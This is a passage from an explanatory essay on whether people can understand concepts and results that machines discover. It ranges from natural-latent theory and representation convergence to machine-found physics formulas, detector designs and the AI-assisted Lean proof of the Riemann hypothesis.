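Few real concepts satisfy the conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for errors. If Bob's latent fails mediation by ε_med bits, and at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent remain after seeing either reading, then

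$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \varepsilon_{med} + 2\varepsilon_{red}$$

The left-hand side is the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's. In one example, a person flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side comes up more often in each. The two results are usually the same, so knowing one leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. The theorem implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

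### Where the guarantee runs out

To apply the theorem to f17, let Alice be the machine and Bob a human scientist. Suppose the output of f17 is a natural latent, and the scientist predicts the measurements as well as the machine does, using concepts that account for all the connections between the measurements. Then those concepts already determine f17, so the scientist could express it in terms of what they know, even if they have never thought of it.

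In a domain that nobody understands, however, people don't predict as well as the machine, and their concepts leave many connections unexplained. The theorem therefore doesn't help someone opening the library for the first time. It gives more support to the idea that people would eventually settle on the same abstractions, because once they could predict and explain the measurements as well as the machine, they would have all the information in its natural latents.

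People whose predictions nearly match a machine's may still not share its abstractions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes two agents who receive a pair of messages, each a million bits long. One agent is almost certain that the second message is a copy of the first, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the first agent's natural latent is the entire message and the second agent's is empty, so their concepts differ by a million bits.

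Commenters questioned whether this is a flaw. A single experiment, which may take few bits to describe, can give scientists good reason to replace one theory with another that uses very different concepts. Still, the example shows that similar predictions do not guarantee similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell later found a guarantee for latents constructed in one particular way, but it weakens as the number of variables grows.

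The theorem has other limits that matter for invented abstractions. Some data has no natural latent, not even an approximate one. The agents also have to agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂, which may be part of what people don't know in a new domain. Many invented abstractions are not latents. The temperature of a gas is a fact about the world that two agents might both track, whereas the function map is a tool for writing programs. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation g exists, and g could be as long and hard to read as a fully expanded program.

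### Whether separately trained networks agree

Most of the recent evidence on convergence comes from neural networks, because researchers can train many of them and compare the results. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks represent the world in more similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

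Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text and found that part of the trend came from the measurements. Some similarity measures give wider networks higher scores by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favors deeper networks because they have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the images, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffled data typically produced.

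Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the overall arrangement of all the items in two networks. After the correction, the correlation between its scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure takes each item's ten nearest neighbours in one network and counts how many are also among its nearest neighbours in the other. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. The better models agreed more about which items are similar, but there was little evidence that they agreed more about the overall arrangement.

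The dispute has continued. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that correcting for the best match among layers can itself remove a trend, and they consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the evidence that networks converge is already overwhelming, but researchers don't agree on what the networks converge towards.

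The main objection is that these networks have similar designs and learn from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, so their agreement could reflect human habits as much as the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more similar than trained ones (a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612). It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. The untrained baseline deserves some caution because chance can inflate CKA, but the objection about shared data doesn't depend on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations.

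This objection is serious for f17 because a system that works on measurements nobody understands has no human captions to learn from. Agreement between image and text models is therefore weak evidence about which abstractions such a system would find.

Physics problems come closer to that situation. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many networks on the same mechanics problems, starting each from a different random state. As the researchers added more physical systems to the training data, the networks tended to converge on the same theory, although they sometimes split into groups. On textbook problems, the networks settled on either the Hamiltonian formulation, which describes motion with positions and momenta, or the Lagrangian, which uses positions and velocities. Physicists use both. The two make the same predictions for ordinary mechanical systems,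 so the choice between them is much like the one between f5 and f6. When the researchers added less standard problems, only the Lagrangian description continued to work.

More varied data can therefore rule out some of the descriptions that a small set of problems allows. But Fu and colleagues built their networks around the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian formulations, which human physicists devised. Networks without that design might have arrived at a shared description that no physicist would recognise, or at no shared description.

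## Formulas and designs that scientists did not expect

Scientists have sometimes had to make sense of a machine's formula or design without knowing the answer beforehand. These cases are closer to f17 than rediscovered laws are, because nobody could match the whole result to something in a textbook. The evidence is messy, though, because the scientists wanted to use the results, not measure how readable they were, and most of what we know about how they came to understand them comes from their own accounts.

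### A formula for clumps of dark matter

Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe and gathers into clumps called halos. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) looked for a formula that predicts how dense the matter is at a halo's position from nearby halos. They used a simulated universe with 215,854 halos. They expressed density as the overdensity, δ, which is 0 where the density is average and 1 where it is twice the average.

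They began by training a neural network. For each pair of neighbouring halos, one part of the network calculated a list of numbers. The network added up the lists from all of a halo's neighbours, and another part turned the total into a prediction. A penalty during training discouraged the network from using more numbers than it needed, and in the end only one number per pair seemed to carry any information. The researchers then gave samples of each part's inputs and outputs to Eureqa, a program that combines algebraic expressions at random and keeps those that are simple and accurate. For halo i, the result was:

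$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\,|r_i - r_j|)^{C_7}}$$

M is a halo's mass, r is its position, and each C is a constant fitted to the data. The formula's average error was 0.088. A formula that the researchers designed by hand had an error of 0.121. It multiplied the total mass within about 60 million light years by a factor that depends on the halo's own mass.

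Cosmologists already knew every quantity in the new formula and could read part of it at once. Each neighbour adds to e, and heavier or closer neighbours add more, as one would expect. Cranmer and colleagues also recognised a well-known relationship between a halo's mass and its environment. They described the other differences from the hand-designed formula as "very interesting, and less clear", and left them for a later study.

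A reader can work out what some of those differences do. Suppose ten halos of mass 1 lie at the same distance as a single halo of mass 10. The hand-designed formula treats the two cases alike. In the new formula, the ten halos contribute in proportion to 10 + 10C₄ and the single halo in proportion to 10 + C₄, so the number of neighbours matters as well as their mass. This calculation doesn't explain why the number should matter.

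The researchers got another clue when they repeated the search without any masses. The new formula had almost the same form, with the relative speed of two halos in place of the neighbour's mass. They suggested that speed can stand in for mass because heavier objects pull others towards them faster. They needed both formulas and their knowledge of gravity to reach this explanation.

Five years later, the formula still had no full explanation. Kyle Cranmer, one of the researchers, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the formula describes the data very well but is "lacking the story about how you get there."

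The formula had an advantage over the network it came from, and that advantage didn't depend on anyone fully understanding the formula. In a further test, the researchers hid the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula of the same form. On the hidden halos, the network's average error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

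### Two equations for a bacterial cell

In Radiolab's *Limits of Science* (2010), the biologist Gürol Süel describes sending Eureqa's developers measurements of how activity inside single bacterial cells changes over time. The program quickly returned two equations. Hod Lipson, one of the developers, says the equations matched the data and also accounted for new data, but adds, "We don't know what they mean." Süel thought at first that his group understood them, then was less sure. Lipson says the equations could not be published at that point because nobody could explain them.

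This evidence comes from a radio interview that did not include the equations, which Süel could not recall when the presenter asked. We therefore cannot judge how complicated they were or whether another biologist might have understood them. The interview also describes the situation only as of August 2010. Still, both scientists had worked on the problem, and both described equations that made good predictions before anyone could explain why.

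One likely reason for the difference from the dark matter formula is that cosmologists could compare their formula with a detailed theory of gravity. Süel remarks that biology is much less well understood than physics or chemistry. When an equation relates two quantities in a cell, biologists may have no general theory that predicts the relation.

Toxicologists face a milder version of this problem. They use "structural alerts", fragments of molecules associated with a particular kind of harm. A chemist can read such a fragment and check whether a new molecule contains it. But *In silico toxicology* notes that alerts found by statistical search often have no known mechanism. Alerts that experts derive from their own knowledge usually come with an explanation, which can suggest how to make a molecule safer.

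### Gravitational-wave detectors

As with a formula, people can know every part of a detector design and still not know why the whole works. LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves in 2015, sends laser light along two four-kilometre arms and measures tiny differences in their length. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a program called Urania to search for better designs.

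Urania starts with a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. It adjusts hundreds of numbers, such as the distance between two mirrors or how much light a mirror lets through. A mirror that lets all light through has no effect, so the program can change the layout by changing the numbers. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it found 50 designs that were more sensitive in simulations than Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO, even when the researchers tuned Voyager for the same frequencies.

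All the components were familiar, and existing software could calculate how each design would perform. But Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first designs were "really not comprehensible by people". They had no symmetry and looked like a mess.

The researchers simplified the most promising designs before trying to explain them. They set each optical element to let through as much or as little light as possible, and kept the change if it barely changed the sensitivity. They removed unnecessary spaces, replaced some groups of mirrors with a single equivalent mirror, and then optimised what remained.

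Next, they looked for parts with a recognisable purpose. Most of the designs they examined shared an unusual L-shaped arrangement in which separate lasers feed the two arms, whereas LIGO uses one laser and splits its beam. Urania had no library, so its designs were like fully expanded programs. The researchers had to find the recurring part and describe what it did, which was in effect library learning by hand.

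Older theory explained much of one design, which was meant to work across a broad range of frequencies. The design sends the signal through an extra three-kilometre cavity before measuring it. The researchers found that fluctuations in the light's strength hardly affected the measurement, which is a sign of a known technique called variational readout. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the design probably relied on principles that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. The design also returns a little of the light from the extra cavity to the main detector, a new feature that improves sensitivity at one low frequency by a factor of 1.4.

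One design, aimed at supernovae, includes mirrors that weigh only ten grams. To test whether the pressure of light on the mirrors mattered, the researchers simulated the design again with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot move. The comparison showed that this pressure made the signal about a thousand times stronger while increasing the noise only slightly, which they could not have discovered just by reading the layout. They identified this as a new form of the "optical spring", a known effect in which light and a movable mirror influence each other.

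The design for studying the aftermath of neutron star collisions was the least intuitive of the three that the researchers explained in detail. To simplify it, they accepted half the sensitivity of Urania's original. The volume of space a detector can survey grows with the cube of its sensitivity, so the simplified design would cover only about an eighth as much. The version people could explain therefore lacked part of what made the original better.

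Accounts differ on how well the researchers understand the designs. Krenn and colleagues write that they could identify the working principles, and the abstract of a later version of *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* refers to "entirely new physics ideas". Quanta Magazine reports that it took months to understand what the program was doing, but Nanowerk (2025) reports that many of its tricks were still completely alien to the researchers. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, write that after half a year of analysis the team could calculate that the designs worked, but still did not understand why or grasp the big picture.

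These accounts can be partly reconciled. The researchers explained the main parts of three of the 50 designs, but they could still lack a general principle that would have led them to the designs. The disagreement also shows how loosely scientists use the word "understand", even about their own work.

Understanding a design can also help researchers find its flaws. Urania evaluated each design at 100 frequencies. When the researchers used fewer, it sometimes produced designs that were extremely sensitive at those frequencies but not between them. These designs scored well but would have made poor detectors. The researchers could recognise and correct this flaw, but a less obvious one might go unnoticed in a design that nobody understood.

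### A better notation for quantum experiments

Mario Krenn had earlier used programs to design tabletop experiments with light. These designs also consisted of familiar parts, but Krenn and Champion write that understanding the physics behind one usually took weeks.

A later example concerned entangled photons, particles of light that share a single quantum state. In the 1990s, Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted. Their method starts with two entangled pairs, and measuring one photon from each pair leaves the other two entangled. An experiment that a program designed for the same purpose looked nothing like Zeilinger's. Krenn told Quanta Magazine, "I was convinced that it must be wrong."

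The design was simpler than Zeilinger's and used ideas from a different area of physics, multiphoton interference. A separate mathematical analysis confirmed that it would work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that it had successfully built the experiment. As with the broadband detector, physicists made sense of the design by connecting it to something they already knew but had not thought to use for this purpose.

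Krenn and his collaborators also tried to produce designs that were easier to understand. They drew on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its typical consequences without doing exact calculations. This is a stricter standard than comprehensibility, which a person can meet by applying a rule by rote.

Their program, Theseus, describes an experiment as a graph, a diagram of points connected by lines. It starts with a graph that covers many possible experiments, adjusts the graph until it produces the desired quantum state, and removes every unnecessary connection. Krenn and Champion report that people can usually understand the resulting graphs immediately. In one case, the researchers saw why a solution worked for the simplest kind of entangled state and extended it to more complicated ones.

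That extension is good evidence of understanding, because the researchers solved a problem the program had not solved. The claim that people usually understand the graphs immediately is weaker evidence, because it comes from the people who developed the notation, and a newcomer would first have to learn it. Still, it suggests that the choice of language can make a large difference to readers even when the physics stays the same.

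### Chess rules that experts could not follow

Chess allows a closer comparison between readable and unreadable versions of the same knowledge. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, researchers used a program called ID3 to learn rules for endgames, when few pieces remain. ID3 produces decision trees. Each branching point in a tree is a question about the position, such as whether the king is in check, and each answer leads to another question or a verdict. Ai and colleagues note that the trees were so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding them.

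In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, Shapiro (1983) asked chess experts to break a problem into smaller parts and name them. The experts then supplied examples for each part, and ID3 used them to learn a small tree for that part. A further tree combined the small trees' answers.

One of the endgames had a white king and pawn against a black king, with Black to move. The question was whether White could win. Shapiro divided it into five subproblems. One of these, "pawn-can-run", was whether the pawn could reach the far side of the board before the black king caught it. Chess players already had a rule of thumb for this, which was to imagine a square on the board and check whether the king could step inside it.

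The harder endgame had a white pawn one step from promotion against a black rook. According to Gaines (1995), Shapiro noted that the chess literature covered this endgame poorly. The experts therefore had no textbook solution. Shapiro's solution used nine small trees arranged in four levels. Some of the trees covered tactics that players already had names for, such as a double attack or a threatened checkmate.

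The rules that Shapiro built from named parts classified every position in this endgame correctly, and so did 50 trees that ID3 learned without the parts. Both started from information about the same familiar board and pieces. The difference for a reader was how they divided up the problem.

People who knew the game chose Shapiro's divisions, whereas a learned library gets its divisions from compression, so his success doesn't show that the library's divisions would be as helpful. The experts could not simply have dictated the rules. Shapiro points out that experts can supply good examples but are often poor at explaining their decisions. In his method, they chose the concepts, and the machine worked out the exact conditions for each one.

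Correct answers without concepts can teach people very little, as a chess database built by the computer scientist Ken Thompson shows. It could defend perfectly with a rook against a queen because it contained the right move for every position, but it contained no rule that a person could read. Thompson invited International Masters to try to beat it. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) quotes Donald Michie, who described the machine's defence as "bizarre and counter-intuitive" to them. For example, it would separate its king from its rook, which players normally avoid.

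### How people came to understand the results

The cases differ in how far people got and in what helped them:

| Result | What helped people understand it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Dark matter formula | Reading its terms and comparing it with other formulas | Partly understood at once, with no full explanation after five years |
| Equations for bacterial cells | Nothing had by August 2010 | Unknown |
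| Gravitational-wave detectors | Simplification, simulated experiments and older theory | Months for a few designs, while many remained unexplained |
| Quantum optics experiments | Older theory and a new notation | Usually weeks, and often immediately with the new notation |
| Chess endgame rules | Rebuilding the rules from parts that experts had named | Not recorded |

Reading the expression was most useful for finding out what each term did. To learn why a result worked, people usually needed outside knowledge, such as a theory of gravity or an old idea about reducing noise. Rebuilding a result from human concepts worked well in chess, but it depended on experts who already had suitable concepts. All these methods would be harder to use in a domain with no existing theory, and the bacterial equations are the closest example.

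Most of these results were new to everyone but built from known primitives. The chess rules are a borderline case, because strong players already knew many of the tactics and only the exact combination was new. The bacterial equations probably belong with the dark matter formula, since their variables stood for things biologists had measured, even if the biologists didn't know how those things affected one another.

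None of the finished results introduced new basic elements, because the machines built them from masses, mirrors and chess pieces that the researchers had chosen. The dark matter study came closest to introducing one at an intermediate stage, when its network had learned a number for each pair of halos and nobody knew what the number represented. Eureqa then found a formula for that number in terms of mass and distance.

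This kind of translation does not always succeed. Cranmer and colleagues also trained networks on simulations in which they knew the forces, then checked whether the networks' internal numbers were simple combinations of those forces. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, springs in two dimensions scored 0.03 with ordinary training and 1.00 with the penalty on unnecessary numbers. Electric charges scored only 0.004 with the same penalty. The researchers got 0.95 by limiting the network in advance to two numbers, one for each dimension of the force. In a domain that nobody understands, they would not have known which limit to choose.

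The published cases probably also make such results look easier to understand than they are. A formula that nobody can explain is harder to publish, as Lipson found, and researchers have little reason to write about an internal number they failed to translate.

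## Machine-found proofs that can be checked before they are understood

Mathematicians can accept a result that nobody can explain, as long as a computer can check the proof. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped to prove several statements that people had failed to prove for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, then the best-known open problem in number theory. Every definition in these proofs is explicit, and a program can verify every step. Mathematicians still did not understand the proofs quickly, so explicit definitions are not enough to make something readable.

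### What a Lean proof contains

These proofs use Lean, the language of the library in which Aksenov and colleagues measured how fast expanded definitions grow. A Lean file contains definitions, theorems, and intermediate results called lemmas, and each of them can use any that came before it. A tiny example, in plainer notation than Lean's, runs:

```
Even(n)    means that n = k + k for some whole number k
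lemma_12   if Even(m) and Even(n), then Even(m + n)
proof      m = a + a and n = b + b,
           so m + n = (a + b) + (a + b)
```

Later proofs can cite lemma_12 without repeating its argument, much as DreamCoder's programs call map without repeating its code. The definition and the lemma work like invented abstractions, and their names make no difference to the computer. If someone replaced "Even" with "D7" throughout the file, Lean would still accept the proof, but a reader would have to work out what D7 means.

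Lean, however, has no mechanism that favors compact libraries. DreamCoder stores a function only if it shortens the combined length of the library and the programs that use it, whereas a Lean file can contain any lemma with a valid proof, even one nearly identical to a lemma in another file. A machine that writes Lean can therefore build a far larger library than it needs.

A small program called the kernel has to approve every proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that users should also run their proofs through checkers written by other people, because two independent programs are unlikely to share a bug. This became more pressing in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding bugs in such software. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

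### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, this function is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the Riemann hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that this means the prime numbers never deviate too far from their expected average pattern.

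On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The longest chain of files in which each imports the one before has 203 links. Alpöge released no written version.

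The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that their checks correspond to four questions the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier. Does the formal statement match the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement, and not a subtly different one? Could it be exploiting a bug in Lean?

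Computers checked the proof in only hours. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every file had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. One independent checker then accepted the complete proof in about 28 minutes.

A human needs to check only the statement. The whole claim fits in two of the 175,187 files, and specialists had vetted Lean's version of the hypothesis before the proof existed. The statement uses only symbols that number theorists share, and the private symbols appear in the steps between the statement and the axioms, which a computer can check.

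Checking a proof before understanding it helps only if people can state what they want to know. A system that works on measurements nobody understands could prove a theorem about f17, a concept it had invented, and Lean could confirm that the theorem follows from the axioms. But the theorem's statement would include f17, which nobody understands, so nobody could tell whether the theorem was worth having.

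### How much of the length was necessary

At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a person would need about 24 years to read Alpöge's proof once. But length alone doesn't make a proof mysterious. A week earlier, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, had drawn attention to a Lean library that checks the Riemann hypothesis only up to a height of 10^8. The library has 240 million lines (66 million without documentation and blank lines), nearly 14 times as many as Alpöge's proof, and took more than 240,000 hours of processor time to build. Yet it raises no questions about new ideas, and nobody needs to read it to know what it establishes, because it confirms over a finite range what everyone expected.

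Some of the length of Alpöge's proof came from choice and haste. He warned that he might have made many strange and suboptimal choices in the argument, and he expected much shorter versions to follow quickly. He also had Claude write the proof out in prose, which he admitted was partly to amuse himself. The prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be larger or smaller than ½. Alpöge considered the text unreadable and did not release it.

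Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Reading it at the same speed would take about 26 working days. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that the new version proves exactly the same statements.

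Sernau's team could discard or restructure almost all of the proof and have a computer confirm that the conclusion still held. This is a substantial advantage of symbolic proofs, because readers who find a machine's lemmas unnatural can replace them and find out at once if the new ones don't work.

Sernau's team also posted an edition intended to be readable, which is about 300,000 lines long, four times as long as the compact one. A system that minimised description length would choose the compact edition. Beyond some point, then, making a proof shorter can make it harder to read.

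Both editions are still far too long for anyone to keep in mind. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador suggests that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads. Such compression has to suit human memory and use concepts people already have, which a line count doesn't measure.

### Known tools in an unfamiliar combination

With most of the excess length gone, the proof could still be hard to read because its ideas are new. Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives an outline of them. For the zeta function, the argument concerns a sum over prime numbers and their powers:

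$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y \log y + (1+\gamma)\,y$$

Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of log 2π, which is about 1.838. At y = 10, for example, the sum runs over 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and G(10) is about 1.861. This differs from log 2π by 0.023, well inside the limit of 0.146.

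The hard part of the proof is an estimate showing that certain combinations of such sums can't rise much above √x anywhere in certain long ranges of x. A zero with a real part greater than ½ would eventually push the sums over that limit, so no such zero exists. The zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of ½, so none has a real part less than ½ either.

Naskręcki describes everything after the estimate as well understood. The estimate relies on established tools, including theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. The proof appears to use them in a new way, chaining together about √x theta lifts, so a bound at x = 1,000,000 would involve around 1,000 of them. Alpöge picked out this length as the one detail that would astonish other mathematicians.

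First impressions from specialists fit this description. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof appears to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of results and conjectures that links number theory to other fields. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

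Zador tried to measure this breadth by sorting, with Claude's help, the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The five included the Riemann proof, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI's proof that a fluid under an outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Riemann proof had the widest spread, as wide as if its steps were divided evenly among 12 fields. It also had the highest share of links between fields. When one step used another, the two belonged to different fields 29% of the time. Zador adds that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that amounts to a new kind of mathematics.

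The map can't support that last statement, because every file had to go into one of the 35 existing fields. A file full of unprecedented definitions would have landed in whichever field its names most resembled. The sorting is also rough. Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns that it was fully automatic. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* sorted the files by a different automatic method, which agreed with a language model's reading only about half the time. The evidence against a new kind of mathematics is therefore mainly early impressions from people who had looked at parts of the proof.

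If those impressions are right, the proof is new to everyone but built from known primitives, like fn0 on an enormous scale. Its breadth creates a difficulty that a small example can't show, because each basic term is familiar to some group of specialists but perhaps nobody knows them all. Nearly three links in ten lead into another field, so a reader soon needs a colleague's help. A team might come to understand such a proof even if no member could explain all of it.

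Readers may also need new concepts to understand a proof that uses only known primitives. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports Alpöge's view that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any genuine difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If Alpöge is right, the concepts that would make the proof easy to follow have yet to be invented, and Claude finished it without them.

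### What people have extracted so far

By 24 November, three days after the certification, even experts were still unsure what the proof meant. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Several people have since tried to explain it.

Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, covering only the zeta function and using the style of classical number theory where it can. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore learn why the Riemann hypothesis follows from the inequality, but not why the inequality holds. McBurnett also describes a 73-page account that Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University wrote with Claude, and a 45-page outline of the shortened proof by Rubinstein.

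The available versions trade length against completeness:

| Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | 17.4 million lines | Nothing |
| Sernau's readable edition | About 300,000 lines | Nothing |
| Sernau's compact edition | About 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses |
| Adriazola's account | 73 pages | Steps that it lists and takes on trust |
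| Naskręcki's summary | Three sentences | Everything, since it is only an outline |

Mathematicians want more than a certificate that a proof is correct. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk by Thorne. According to Torres, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

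Within ten days of the announcement, a company called Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number fields, which is one sign that it is reusable, although the extension still depends on three published theorems. This is weaker evidence of understanding than the similar extension by Krenn's group in quantum optics because, as McBurnett notes, AI is doing much of the searching, drafting and formalising in all of these efforts. A company could therefore extend the method without any of its employees understanding it. King's test, whether researchers taught by a system can solve problems they could not solve before, would show whether they did, but nobody has yet applied it to this proof.

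### Proofs that people digested faster

In his post of 20 November, Tao ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were, with the Riemann proof last. The most digested is a proof that an idealised fluid without friction can develop infinite speeds in a finite time, with no outside force. It has both a human-readable version and a Lean version. The second is a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with friction. Its paper still needs proper writing up, but Tao finds the general strategy clear. The proof uses a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies nearby.

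Specialists had expected a proof for Navier–Stokes to take roughly that route. They could recognise the strategy before they had followed the details, just as physicists recognised an inner product in DreamCoder's library.

It also helps to have an author who can explain the argument. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had proved related results for fluids under an outside force. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas by phone to Tao (2026), who could then summarise the strategy in a few sentences. The construction keeps adding small, rapid ripples to the flow, and the slower motion amplifies each ripple until it dominates. Tao hopes that Alpöge can similarly help explain the Riemann proof. But Alpöge has acknowledged that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end and that he hasn't mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

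The September fluid proofs also extended an approach that two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had developed, so experts knew what each part of the construction was supposed to achieve. A function such as f17 has no known purpose and no earlier attempt to compare it with, so it could be harder to understand than any of these proofs even if it were far shorter.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

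In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that a formally certified answer does not really solve a mathematical problem. They distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a mechanical check can satisfy, from an intelligible one, which requires ideas that people can grasp, share and build on. For most of history the two went together because nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true, but AI has removed that constraint.

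After the Riemann announcement, De Toffoli and Duede developed the argument further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that proofs are special because a person can in principle check one without trusting anybody else.

Lean partly meets this demand. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check, and dozens of people compiled the code within a day, although they had to trust software instead of following the argument. An unintelligible proof can also be useful. Yates points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those results now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone can explain why the hypothesis is true.

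De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proof is valuable, and they consider the opposite failure at least as serious. An example appeared on the same day as Alpöge's proof, when the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. People could read it, and one expert had been doing so for months. Within hours of the posting, readers using AI models reported problems. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 false statements. They also found that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

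A readable text published next to a checked proof may present a different argument, which the computer has not verified. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the written proof that accompanied it. A language model's description of an invented function could likewise fail to match the function.

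Tao accepts machine-found proofs as proofs and is more concerned with what mathematicians do with them afterwards. In "Mathematics in the age of AI", a lecture from the summer of 2026 that McBurnett quotes, Tao asks mathematicians to put less emphasis on being the first to prove something and more on "proof digestion". Digestion includes explaining, refereeing and publishing a result, and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof", which Tao regards as the most valuable part of the process.

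Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. A Lean file doesn't contain this information. It records which lemmas depend on which others, but doesn't distinguish a routine calculation from a breakthrough. Huiberts complains that OpenAI neglected this duty when it spread 372 results over 719 documents. At that rate, even short proofs could accumulate faster than people can read them.

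Unexplained proofs may also discourage people from looking for explanations. In early September, before the fluid results appeared, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers can already simulate fluids well, so an answer would have little practical value. Mathematicians cared about the problem largely because of the methods they expected to develop while solving it, and they may have less reason to develop them once they know the answer.

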